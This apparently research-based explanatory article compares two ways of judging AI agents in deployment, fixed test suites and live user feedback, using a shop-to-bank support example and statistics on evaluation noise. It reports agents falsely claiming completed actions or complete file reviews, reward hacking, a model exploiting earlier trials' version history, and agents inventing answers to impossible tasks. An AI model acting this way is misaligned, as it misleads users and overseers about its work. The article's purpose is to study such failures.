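# Evaluating AI agents in deployment: fixed test suites and feedback from real use

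## What are the two ways of evaluating an agent, and when is a domain new?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. For example, a refund agent can look up the order, check the refund rules and send the money, whereas a chatbot can only answer questions about refunds. Companies run agents in customer support, programming and research, and anyone who runs one needs to know how well it works.

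A team can evaluate an agent in two broad ways. It can write a test suite, a fixed set of tasks with criteria for success, and run the agent on it before any customer uses the agent. Or it can deploy the agent and collect live feedback, meaning any evidence of quality from real use. Many teams eventually do both, though not in the same order. Anthropic first evaluated Claude Code, a programming agent, through feedback from employees and outside users and added tests later, according to its *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The choice is harder when an agent moves into work it has never done, because the team has neither a test suite for that work nor any record of use.

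Both methods evaluate the whole agent rather than the model inside it. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the car under various driving conditions. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5 in a support agent, it stopped looking up the customer's data before replying because the instructions had never explicitly told it to, and adding one line fixed the problem.

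### What counts as success

A task is one test case, with defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task. Evaluators usually run several trials per task because a language model's output varies from run to run. The transcript is the full record of a trial or a real case, including every message, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state of the agent's environment when the agent finishes, usually the contents of a database. A grader is the code, person or other language model (an LLM judge) that decides whether a trial succeeded.

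An agent's transcript may not match the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends the conversation with "Your flight has been booked", but the database contains no reservation.

When agents fail, they often claim to have done something they did not do. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 transcripts of simulated customer-service conversations. Agents failed in 895 of 4,029 retail conversations, and in 47% of those failures, or roughly one retail conversation in ten, the agent's closing message claimed an action that had not happened. Such false claims made up a similar share of failures for an airline (45%) but only 3% for telephone support, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Advani acknowledges that one such domain is too few to establish that the checking made the difference. The labels came from pattern-matching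 on the closing messages and agreed with human readers in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Those transcripts came from models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which have since been replaced, but newer models do the same thing. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review every file in a collection. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, 10.3% of complaints were about an agent that misstated what it had done.

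Both methods of evaluation can miss these failures. A grader that reads only the closing message will pass them, and so will a satisfied customer who has not yet checked the account.

### One run of a test suite

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a test suite built around an imaginary online shop. The suite shows what makes up a domain, a kind of work with its own tasks, rules, tools and users. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Agents work with 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a written policy on cancellations, returns and exchanges. The suite has 115 tasks.

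In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for their cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The shop's policy allows one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can make only one.

A run begins when the test software sets the database to its starting state and gives the agent the policy and the tools. A second language model plays Mei Davis from a script that the agent cannot see, and opens the conversation. The agent has to look up the order, work out the savings, report them and, once she has chosen, call the tool that files the return. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, the grader (here plain code) makes two checks. The final database must match the one correct end state, with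 a return filed for the bottle and nothing else altered. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. If both checks pass the trial scores 1, otherwise 0. The software then moves on to the remaining tasks, repeats each one several times and averages the results. (A stricter statistic, pass^k, gives the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k trials of the same task.)

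Only the tasks and the success criteria are fixed. The conversation differs every time because two language models generate it as they go. The grader also checks less than the shop cares about. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that files the return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still scores 1. Catching that requires grading the transcript too, using code, an LLM judge or a human reader.

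### One cycle of live feedback

Live feedback starts from a real case. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a full feedback cycle at Airbnb, where a language-model system drafts replies and human support staff decide what to send. This is close to what engineers call shadow mode, in which an agent proposes actions on real cases while a person or the old system acts.

When a customer writes in, the system searches the company's policies and past cases and drafts two replies. The employee marks the better draft, records whether she used it and why, rates the documents the system found, and flags any policy she needed that the search missed. These marks do much to show where a fault lies, since a missing policy points to the search and a clumsy draft built on the right documents points to the writing. Reviewers check the marks against what the employee sent, and engineers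 use them to retrain the search, ranking and writing models. Before deploying the new models, the engineers try them on a prepared evaluation set, so even this cycle includes a small fixed test. In the pilot, 40 employees annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, and the time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks.

The change doesn't have to involve retraining. At Nubank, domain experts edit one component of the agent's instructions. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) left the model unchanged and gave the agent a searchable memory. After each case, the agent added a short rule for what action to take when that situation arises. Cycles can also be much faster than Airbnb's. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its agent on signals from users in about five hours.

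The signals come in several kinds:

- Ratings are scores that users give directly, such as the "how likely are you to recommend us" question that Nubank asks right after a support conversation.
- Edits and retries are traces in behaviour: the user rewrites the agent's work, asks again, or sends an irritated follow-up.
- Complaints come from users who take the trouble to report a fault, often with the failed case attached.
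- Expert corrections come from someone who knows the work and supplies the right action, as Airbnb's staff did when they flagged a missing policy.
- Measured outcomes are facts recorded afterwards, such as whether the refund arrived or whether the customer still needed a human.
- A/B tests assign real users at random to two versions of the agent and compare them on any of the measures above.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to versions and compares the other signals, so that a difference between versions has a clear cause. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) treats randomized tests as the standard for deciding on changes to live systems, but each test takes up user traffic and needs several days to produce a result. Nubank combined its tests with a canary release, which gives a new version to a small share of users first. Each new variant of its card-delivery agent started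 at 1% of traffic.

The signals also differ in how much they tell the team. Tablan and colleagues separate an outcome verdict, which records only that a case succeeded or failed, from a correction, which also gives the action that would have been right. A customer who confirms that the problem is solved supplies a verdict. An expert's review of a botched case supplies a correction. The team gets far more verdicts than corrections in most kinds of work, since a correction needs somebody who knows the answer and has time to write it down. (Users who volunteer a verdict are also not a fair sample of all users, which is a separate problem.)

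### Measuring an agent and improving it

A team can use thumbs-down ratings both to measure an agent and to improve it. It can count them to learn how often the agent disappoints people, and it can open the transcripts, find the mistakes and change the agent. People who say that an agent "learns from feedback" often mean only using it to improve the agent.

The experiment by Tablan and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They ran an agent four times through 97 simulated banking tasks, and after each failure the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for its memory. It solved 9 tasks in the first round, then 18, then 16, then 23. The corrections did the improving. The count did the measuring, and without it nobody would have known that the third round was slightly worse than the second. Both came from the benchmark's own answer key, which is never late or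 mistaken in the way real feedback is. (The three work for the company behind the memory system they tested.)

The cases were also the same each time, and only the conversation varied. The rising count therefore shows that the agent got better at situations it had already met, but not how it would do on unfamiliar kinds of task. More generally, once a team has used a case to change the agent, success on that case is weak evidence of how the agent will do on the next one.

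Test suites carry the same risk, because teams also use them to improve the agent. Gupta and colleagues describe a fast loop, in which a failed test leads directly to a corrected instruction, and a slow loop, in which results from real customers lead to larger changes. They tuned the LLM judges in the fast loop on 70% of their labelled conversations and reported accuracy only on the remaining 30%. Keeping the data for improvement and evaluation separate takes more effort with live feedback. Cursor trains its agent on user signals and also judges new versions by user signals, such as whether the agent's edits stay in the code. It warns of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise the measured score without doing better work. Comparing versions in an A/B test on new users avoids reusing old cases, but it does not help if the signal is a poor measure of good work.

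### From the shop to the bank

Suppose a support agent has worked for a shop for some time, and its owner now wants to use it at a bank that handles 200 support cases a week. The case is invented, but both domains have well-studied counterparts. The τ-bench shop can stand for the old domain, and the simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which extends τ-bench, can stand for the new one.

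The tasks change first, from cancellations and exchanges to disputed transactions, replacement cards and account closures. A task at the simulated bank takes 9.5 tool calls on average, and the longest takes 33.

The rules change too, and there are many more of them. The shop's agent receives its whole policy at the start, whereas the bank's agent has to find what applies among 698 documents. A habit of doing what customers ask can then mislead it. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the policy for that card and its recent transactions requires the agent to cancel it. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models the relevant documents, the best one solved only 39.7% of the tasks. Some of a bank's rules are also law, so the bank cannot relax them for convenience. For example, *CXBench* (2026) includes a task on an unauthorized debit whose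 requirements come from statute.

The tools are different. At the simulated bank, the agent starts with 14 tools and can unlock 51 more, but only if it finds them mentioned in the documents.

Some users are also trying to commit fraud. *FraudBench* (2026) adds fraudsters to the same simulated bank, and several of their schemes depend on whether the agent verifies the caller's identity before doing anything else. Finally, errors at a bank cost more than a wrongly exchanged pet bed. Gupta and colleagues warn that a single mishandled case can bring significant losses.

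A domain is new to an agent when enough of these things have changed that the agent's past record no longer predicts its performance. Newness comes in degrees. A second shop with a different returns policy is slightly new, while the bank is new in all five respects.

Published scores suggest that an agent's record in one domain can be a poor guide to its performance in another. *XYEval* (2026) lists five models from 2026 that solve between 81% and 90% of the retail tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On the banking tasks, the best result in March 2026 was about 25.5%, and by the start of December the top score listed by Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* had doubled to 51.3%. The retail and banking scores come from different models on different tests, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) compares the same model across domains. GPT-4.1 Nano,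 a small and fairly old model, solved 81% of the retail tasks and 32% of the customer support tasks. All sixteen models in that comparison did worse on customer support than on the benchmark as a whole.

So the bank cannot just adopt the shop's results. It can write its own test suite, or deploy the agent and learn from real cases, but it has only 200 cases a week. At that rate, collecting as many cases as Airbnb's staff annotated would take about six months, and a canary release at 1% of traffic would give the new agent two customers a week. Before relying on either method, the bank needs to know what faults the method can detect, how far to trust the result, and how much human work it takes.

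## What can a team know about an agent in a new domain before anyone uses it there?

Many teams deploy agents without a test suite. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system, or worked directly with a client until the client was satisfied.

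The researchers also ran an online survey, which drew 306 valid responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods. Of those, 23 (74%) used human checking and 16 used an LLM judge. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but people could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show how much they relied on human checking. The figure also combines checks before launch with checks on live cases.

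Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through professional contacts and advertised the survey at Berkeley events and on social networks. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data come from April to November 2025, so practice may have changed since. A bigger problem for judging whether a team needs a test suite is that the study covers only agents that had reached users. It would not include a team that skipped testing and then abandoned its agent before a pilot.

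The interviewed teams had practical reasons for going without. Regulated fields such as insurance underwriting have no public data, so a team has to write every test by hand with experts. This is slow: one team spent months on its first 40 or so scenarios and another six months getting to about 100. A company that sells voice agents customises the tools, products and dialogue for each client, and would need a new suite each time. In some fields the right answer also arrives late. An insurance agent's mistakes show up as financial losses or as patients waiting for approval. (That last reason is not much of an argument for live feedback, which suffers from the same delay.)

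These teams tend to limit what the agent can do instead of testing it heavily beforehand. Some agents can only read data, and others propose an action that an engineer then carries out. These limits reduce the harm from unexpected behavior, but the team still doesn't know how the agent will behave. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 19 left testing to developers as a side task, seven had no explicit criteria for judging their agent, and 17 had little confidence that a model update improved their product.

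### Do scores from other domains carry over?

A team with no tests of its own could look at published scores. *ShellBench* (2026) lists seven public test suites for professional work, including APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, and GDPval, in which experts compare models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations.

AlphaEval, a suite built by Lu and colleagues, runs the same agents on very different kinds of work. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies and cover six domains. Lu and colleagues tested 14 agents, each pairing one of six models with one of four harnesses (the software around the model). The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, averaged 64.41 out of 100. The average across all 14 agents ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. The best agent's scores ranged more widely, from 83.35 in procurement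 to 35.91 in human resources.

Some of that range comes from the grading. In one human resources task, the agent reads 24 CVs for an internship and picks six, and the grader compares its picks with the company's actual interview decisions. If the company also picked six, choosing at random would score 25 on average. If the other hiring tasks are similar, a mean of 30 is barely better than chance, though the company's choices may have been hard for anyone to predict. Code grades the procurement tasks by checking whether a purchase meets every constraint, and an LLM judge awards points for technology research. Because the grading differs, a 60 in one domain isn't equivalent to a 60 in another.

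Comparing the agents' ranks avoids this problem, and the ranks don't carry over reliably either. The model Kimi K2.5, running in the Codex harness, came third of 14 in human resources and last in procurement. A company that had chosen it for its hiring results would have made the worst available choice for purchasing. With 11 hiring tasks, third place is a shaky result, but it's the kind of result on which teams choose agents. Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent, and was in the top agent in every domain. (It was also the LLM judge, and a judge may favour its own work, but it led in procurement too, where code does the grading.)

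The harness mattered about as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code but 53.45 in Codex, an 11-point gap. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. Three repeated runs of the top agent varied by only about two points, so chance probably doesn't explain gaps this large. A bank can't assume that a model with a good published score will do as well in the bank's own software.

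These scores date from April 2026. No later AlphaEval results appear to be public, but newer models have come out since, and the best agents today would probably score above 64. Newer comparisons still show differences between domains. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, published in October 2026, sixteen models averaged 90% on onboarding tasks, 77% on travel and 56% on customer support.

Domains that are hard for some agents seem to be hard for others too. *NatureBench* (2026) tested ten coding agents on matching the best results in published scientific papers. They succeeded 60.0% of the time in the easiest of six scientific domains and 17.9% in the hardest, and the order of difficulty was roughly the same for all ten. The correlation between each agent's ranking of the domains and the overall ranking was between 0.71 and 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. So if other agents do badly at banking,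 the shop's agent will probably do badly too, whatever its record with returns and exchanges. Other agents' scores in the new domain are likely to be a better guide than the agent's own scores in the old one.

That is reason enough for the bank to be careful, but the bank needs its own tests to find out which of its rules the agent will break.

### Tests from people who do the work

The bank can start with the employees who now handle its cases. Lu and colleagues describe in unusual detail how to turn what such employees know into tests. They spent about a month with each company and met at least weekly.

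First, the company demonstrated its work from beginning to end, which often showed that the job was harder than the company had described. One clinical-data company asked for help "converting Word documents to JSON", but the work involved identifying the phases of a clinical trial, extracting the rules that trigger each form, matching the fields and checking the constraints. Next, the researchers and the company agreed on a part of the work that could stand alone as a task. Experts then supplied or checked the right answer, preferably one taken from a real business decision such as an interview shortlist. The finished task contained a request in ordinary language, the input files, a time limit and a grading script. Finally, the researchers ran agents on the tasks and revised the tasks with the company, usually three or four times.

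They left the requests as vague as real ones because working out what the customer wants is part of the difficulty. The grader still needs a definite answer. Anthropic suggests having two experts independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and having the team write a reference solution to prove the task is possible. If an agent fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard.

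Tests written by experts can include rules that nobody has written down. Lu and colleagues found that practitioners considered some requirements too obvious to mention, and agents broke them while meeting every stated goal. Experts can also turn a vague idea of good work into many small checks. One suite that *ShellBench* describes has 14,284 pass-or-fail criteria for 200 professional tasks, or about 71 per task.

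Experts who design tasks tend to leave out the mess around them. An expert who assembles only the documents a task needs has already done part of the agent's searching. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) concludes that expert-designed tasks specify requirements most precisely, while tasks built from real workspaces reproduce more of what happens when someone hands over a job. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested the same agents in a simulated company that existed before the tasks and in smaller environments that experts had built for each task. On seven of the eight tasks, agents passed more of the criteria in the smaller environments. The main difference was in finding the evidence. In the full company, 175 checks failed because the agent never reached the relevant information, compared with 63 in the smaller environments.

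The choice of expert also affects the pass rate. Within the same task, switching from one expert's environment to another's changed it by 6.6 percentage points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents in the study. If one employee writes all of the bank's tests, the score will partly reflect how that employee imagines the work.

### Tests from written rules

A team can also derive tests from a bank's policies before any customer uses the agent. In the lost wallet case at the simulated bank, for example, the agent has to cancel the card, not freeze it. The test writer creates a customer with the relevant card and recent transactions, writes the request, and works out from the policy what the database should contain afterwards. For a second test, the writer changes the card or the transactions so that freezing becomes correct.

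The second test matters because an agent could pass the first by cancelling every card. Anthropic ran into a similar problem with web search in its chatbot. A model that searches for almost everything would score well on tests that cover only questions where it should search, so the team also wrote questions that the model should answer from memory. The team revised both the instructions and the tests many times to get the balance right.

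Software can help derive the tests. Komoravolu and Mrini (2025), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, describe an earlier system, ALMITA, in which a language model writes a customer-support procedure, turns it into a flow chart with some noise added, and follows different paths through the chart to produce different conversations. A bank could use its own procedures instead of invented ones. AutomationBench, another suite in the *ShellBench* list, combines business rules with deliberately misleading records in 600 workflows and uses code to check the final state.

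Starting from written rules lets the team check which rules have a test. That is already a large job with hundreds of documents, and single rules are the easy part, because many cases involve several at once. Any errors or gaps in the documents also carry over to the tests. An agent can pass by following an outdated policy, or fail for making an exception that staff routinely make but nobody recorded.

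Tests written from rules should include some requests that no rule permits, because customers will make them. Some of AlphaEval's procurement problems had no solution because the constraints conflicted. Most agents made up a "best effort" answer instead of reporting that the problem was impossible. The equivalent at a bank would be an agent that invents a way to meet a request it should have refused.

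### Tests from another model

The least expensive way to get tests is to have another language model write them. Komoravolu and Mrini built a system that writes tests aimed at an agent's likely weaknesses. It reads the agent's code, asks the developer what the agent should do, and searches papers and bug reports for problems with similar agents. It then lists possible weaknesses, and the developer can correct the list. For each weakness, the system invents a customer, plays that customer in a conversation with the agent, and grades the result from 1 to 10.

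The system sets the difficulty of each new test based on the agent's earlier grades, to find the level at which the agent starts to fail. The first test has a difficulty of 5.5 out of 10. The second has a difficulty of about 7.9 if the agent got a perfect grade on the first, and about 3.1 if it got the lowest grade. After that, the system sets the difficulty by averaging over all the results so far, giving most weight to middling grades.

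To validate the system, Komoravolu and Mrini had ten professional annotators test the same two agents, a travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles. Each annotator invented three customers per agent, held the conversations and noted the problems. The table shows the results for the travel planner. A high grade means the agent did well.

| Possible weakness | Annotators who reported it (of 10) | Generator's grade for the agent (of 10) |
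|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or contradicting earlier details | 7 | 7.2 |
| Tone | 5 | not tested |
| Handling the customer's constraints | 5 | 6.3 |
| Structure and formatting | 2 | not tested |
| Speed | 1 | 6.9 |
| Unsafe or illegal requests | 0 | 5.8 |
| Ambiguous references | 0 | 8.2 |
| Malformed input | 0 | 8.7 |
| Returning to the topic after a digression | 0 | 8.7 |
| Contradictory constraints | 0 | 8.9 |

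The generator took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators took ten days, including scheduling. For the travel planner, it tested five areas where no annotator had reported anything. The agent scored above 8 in four of them, so the generator had mostly found things that the agent did well. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that the generator found more diverse and more severe failures than the experts. The result for the article writer is more impressive, because the agent scored only 3.5 on contradictory instructions, a weakness that none of the ten people had reported. The generator missed tone completely for both agents, although half the annotators complained about the travel planner's tone.

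The results also warrant caution because the same model wrote and graded the tests, and nobody independently checked whether the extra weaknesses would trouble a real user. The grades depended heavily on the background research, too. Without the code and the web search, the article writer's grade for citations fell from 6.0 to 1.7, while its grade for remembering context rose from 4.3 to 8.5. The models behind the system date from 2025, and newer ones would probably write better tests. But two agents are too few to show that generated tests find the faults that matter in an unfamiliar domain.

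A test generator can produce a huge variety of conversations and still cover few of the agent's rules. *NEO* (Wang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that eBay developers used to test a chatbot for sellers. Before each message, the system chooses whether to follow up, repeat the question or change the subject, what kind of request to make, and how angry or pleased to sound. A five-message conversation can take 5! = 120 shapes, and each message can combine any of four types of request with any of 21 levels of tone. That makes 120 × 84⁵, or about 500 billion, possible conversations. But asking about the same refund in 21 different tones tests only one refund rule. The chatbot was also already in use, so its developers knew what sellers asked about, whereas the bank's team would have to guess what its customers will ask.

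### How realistic are simulated customers?

In tests of customer-service agents, a language model usually plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks for a shop and an airline. They also had 31 simulators play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

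The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. People often sent short messages and left out information until the agent asked for it. In the comparison with GPT-4o, 29% of the human turns were short, compared with 1% of the model's. A simulator would typically open with a full name, email address, order number and date. Simulators were also more polite, and tended to try another approach when people would have complained. At the bank this could hide a serious fault, because an agent that always receives complete details is never tested on whether it asks for missing ones.

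The bank can't just subtract ten points or so, because the error isn't constant. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than it did with real people, apparently because those models had trouble following their instructions. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues kept the same agent (based on GPT-4o, now an old model) and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks moved from 67.0% to 75.9%.

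The researchers then compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. On tasks that the agent had solved in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of American participants. On tasks that it had never solved in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8%. Chance partly explains this second result, because the researchers picked those tasks after the agent had failed them in all five simulated runs, and it would have done better on some of them in a sixth. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain that way.

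The agent's success also varied with the customer's dialect, which the average didn't show. It succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's results matched the second group's less closely. A bank that tested only with simulated customers would have no reason to suspect these differences.

A team could try to fix the simulator, but that is difficult. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it behave more like their participants, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell. Their sample was also limited, because the participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role with none of their own money at stake.

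Checking a simulator is also difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent. They then applied the checks from four earlier studies. The best set caught six kinds of fault, and the set from the study with 451 participants caught none. The researchers' own new checks caught all ten, but they had also designed the faults. When they applied the new checks to six simulators, none was best on every measure.

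Those checks compare simulated users with records of real ones, in this case 351 sessions. A team entering a new domain has no such records before launch, but it can pay people to play customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard. If the agent that does better with simulated customers also does better with people, the team has some reason to trust the rest of the simulated results.

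### The first 20 to 50 tasks

Anthropic advises teams to begin with a small suite of "20-50 simple tasks drawn from real failures". It argues that early changes to an agent often have big effects, which a small suite can detect even though its score will be imprecise.

The number seems reasonable for the bank, but finding the tasks is a problem because an agent that nobody has used has no record of failures. Anthropic suggests looking in the bug tracker and the support queue, which only helps once the product is live. It also suggests starting with whatever developers already check by hand, which does work before launch. Bank employees could also spend a week before launch pretending to be customers and trying to make the agent go wrong, since any failures they found would be real failures of the agent.

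The bank also has records of people doing the same work, about 10,000 cases in the past year at 200 a week. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, five had built their own test suites, four of them from existing material such as support tickets, system logs and old test cases. The bank's team could take 40 typical or costly requests from its records, ask two employees to agree on the right action for each, check their answers against the written policy, and use a model to produce awkward variations. The old cases would show what customers ask for and where staff make mistakes, but they contain no examples of the different mistakes an agent makes, such as announcing a refund that it never sent.

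## How far can the score of a fixed test suite be trusted?

Suppose the bank's team writes 50 tasks, runs the agent once on each, and it passes 40. The 80% score could mislead the team for three reasons. Chance may have helped the agent, so another run or another 50 tasks would give a different score. The grader may have marked some trials wrongly. Or the tasks may not resemble what customers ask for, in which case even a precise, correctly marked score wouldn't measure how well the agent handles their requests. Adding tasks reduces the effect of chance but does not make the grader more accurate.

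### How much of the score is chance?

If the 50 tasks are a random sample of the requests the bank could have tested, the standard error of a pass rate p over n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a pass rate of 80%, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 11 points, so it runs from 69% to 91%. The bank can't tell whether its agent fails nearly one request in three or fewer than one in ten. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and reducing it to 3 points takes almost 700 tasks.

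Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes the tasks are independent. If ten of the 50 tasks concern the same rule about lost cards, an agent that misreads the rule will probably fail all ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error on two popular tests.

Repeating each task is much easier than writing new ones, but it reduces only the variance that comes from the model's varying answers to the same task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the variance that comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose the bank's agent always passes 35 of its tasks, never passes 5, and passes the other 10 half the time. The average is still 80%, and the variance of 0.16 consists of 0.11 from differences between tasks and 0.05 from varying answers to the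 same task. Running each task ten times cuts the 0.05 to 0.005, and the margin becomes 1.96 × √(0.115/50), or 9.4 points. Treating the 500 trials as 500 separate tasks would wrongly give a margin of 3.5 points.

The trials also have to be independent of each other, so each one needs a clean environment. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. A shortage of memory on the test machine can also lower the score by making several trials fail together.

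Even on a large suite, an agent's score can vary enough by chance to matter when the same tasks are run again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 programming tasks. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to 0, which is supposed to make it pick the most likely next word every time, did not remove the variation. An improvement of two or three points between single runs may therefore be due to chance.

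An agent's score on a single task can vary much more between runs than its overall score. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a programming agent on 32 combinations of scenario and user. The agent passed the formal checks every time on 15 combinations, never on one, and only sometimes on the other 16. Yet the standard deviation of its overall score was only about one point out of 100.

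Teams often care less about the score itself than about which of two agents is better. To compare them, a team should run both on the same tasks. Suppose a second agent passes 35 of the bank's 50 tasks, ten points below the first. If the agents had worked on separate sets of 50 tasks, the margin of error on that gap would be about 17 points. Now suppose they worked on the same tasks, and both passed 34, only the first passed 6, only the second passed 1, and both failed 9. The margin falls to about 10 points, because mostly the same tasks are hard for both agents and that shared difficulty cancels out. But the agents differ on only seven tasks, and if they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 6–1 would still occur by chance one time in eight. The bank shouldn't choose between the agents on such weak evidence.

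Repetition is more useful for comparing two models. Wang gives the example of a suite of 164 programming questions on which models score about 50%. Two models' scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the models answer different questions, and by 8 points if they answer the same ones. Averaging over repeated answers to the same questions lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

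### What an average hides

Two other statistics describe how success varies from trial to trial. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task, while pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone can check several attempts and keep the best. Pass^k suits a bank, where a hundred customers may make the same request and each expects it to work.

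To estimate pass^k, a team runs each task several times and counts the successes. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 120 groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. The team then averages these estimates across all tasks.

Cubing an agent's average success rate gives its pass^3, the chance that it passes three trials of a task in a row, only if it is equally likely to succeed on every task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and therefore passes three in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. But if the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, it still averages 75%, and its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125)/2, or about 56%.

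Real agents can be much further from the simple calculation. In *SWE-Serve*, a suite of 53 programming tasks by Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 5 had this same average, solving 75% of the tasks per attempt, but it solved 70% in all three attempts. Almost all of its failures were on tasks that it failed repeatedly. Two other models tied at 55% per attempt. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 74% of the tasks at least once and 42% every time, while GPT-5.6 Luna solved 64% at least once and 45% every time.

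The difference affects what the bank can do about the failures. If an agent consistently fails on a quarter of request types, the bank can send those requests to employees. If it fails a quarter of the time on every type, the bank can't safely leave any of them to the agent, although the average customer fares equally well in both cases.

### Running only part of a suite

Running a full suite repeatedly takes time and money, so some teams run only part of it. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent at Meta that answers data questions from employees and other users. The agent has tens of thousands of monthly users, and one run of its 519-question suite takes about three hours. The study used the earlier half of 574 past runs to calibrate ways of shortening the suite and the later half to test those methods.

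The most accurate method chose each question based on the answers so far. In its simplest form, a statistical model gives each question a difficulty β and each run an ability θ, and predicts the probability of a pass as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). The next question is the one whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, because a question the agent will almost certainly pass or fail adds little information. The best version estimated several abilities instead of one. After 200 of the 519 questions (38.5%), the model predicted the remaining results, and the estimated score differed from the full score by 1.03 points on average.

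The team deployed a simpler method, which sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into 200 bands and took the middle question from each. This gave an average error of 1.40 points, compared with 1.79 for 200 questions picked at random. The adaptive method has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, whereas Meta's system runs questions in parallel. A fixed subset also contains the same questions every time, so engineers can see which ones an agent stops answering correctly after an update. Without recalibration, the subset worked nearly as well on five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.47 points.

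These errors are relative to the full suite, which has a chance error of its own. At a pass rate of 80%, 519 independent questions would leave a margin of error of about 3.4 points. She and Lin also didn't measure how often a shortened suite misses a regression. If only one question covers a rule, a subset of 200 will probably leave it out. The bank has 50 tasks and no past runs, so it should run them all.

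### Did the grader mark the trials correctly?

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and a few days later 95%, without any change to the model. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that maintains the suite, replacing the team's own harness with Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting the tasks and their grading raised it to 95%.

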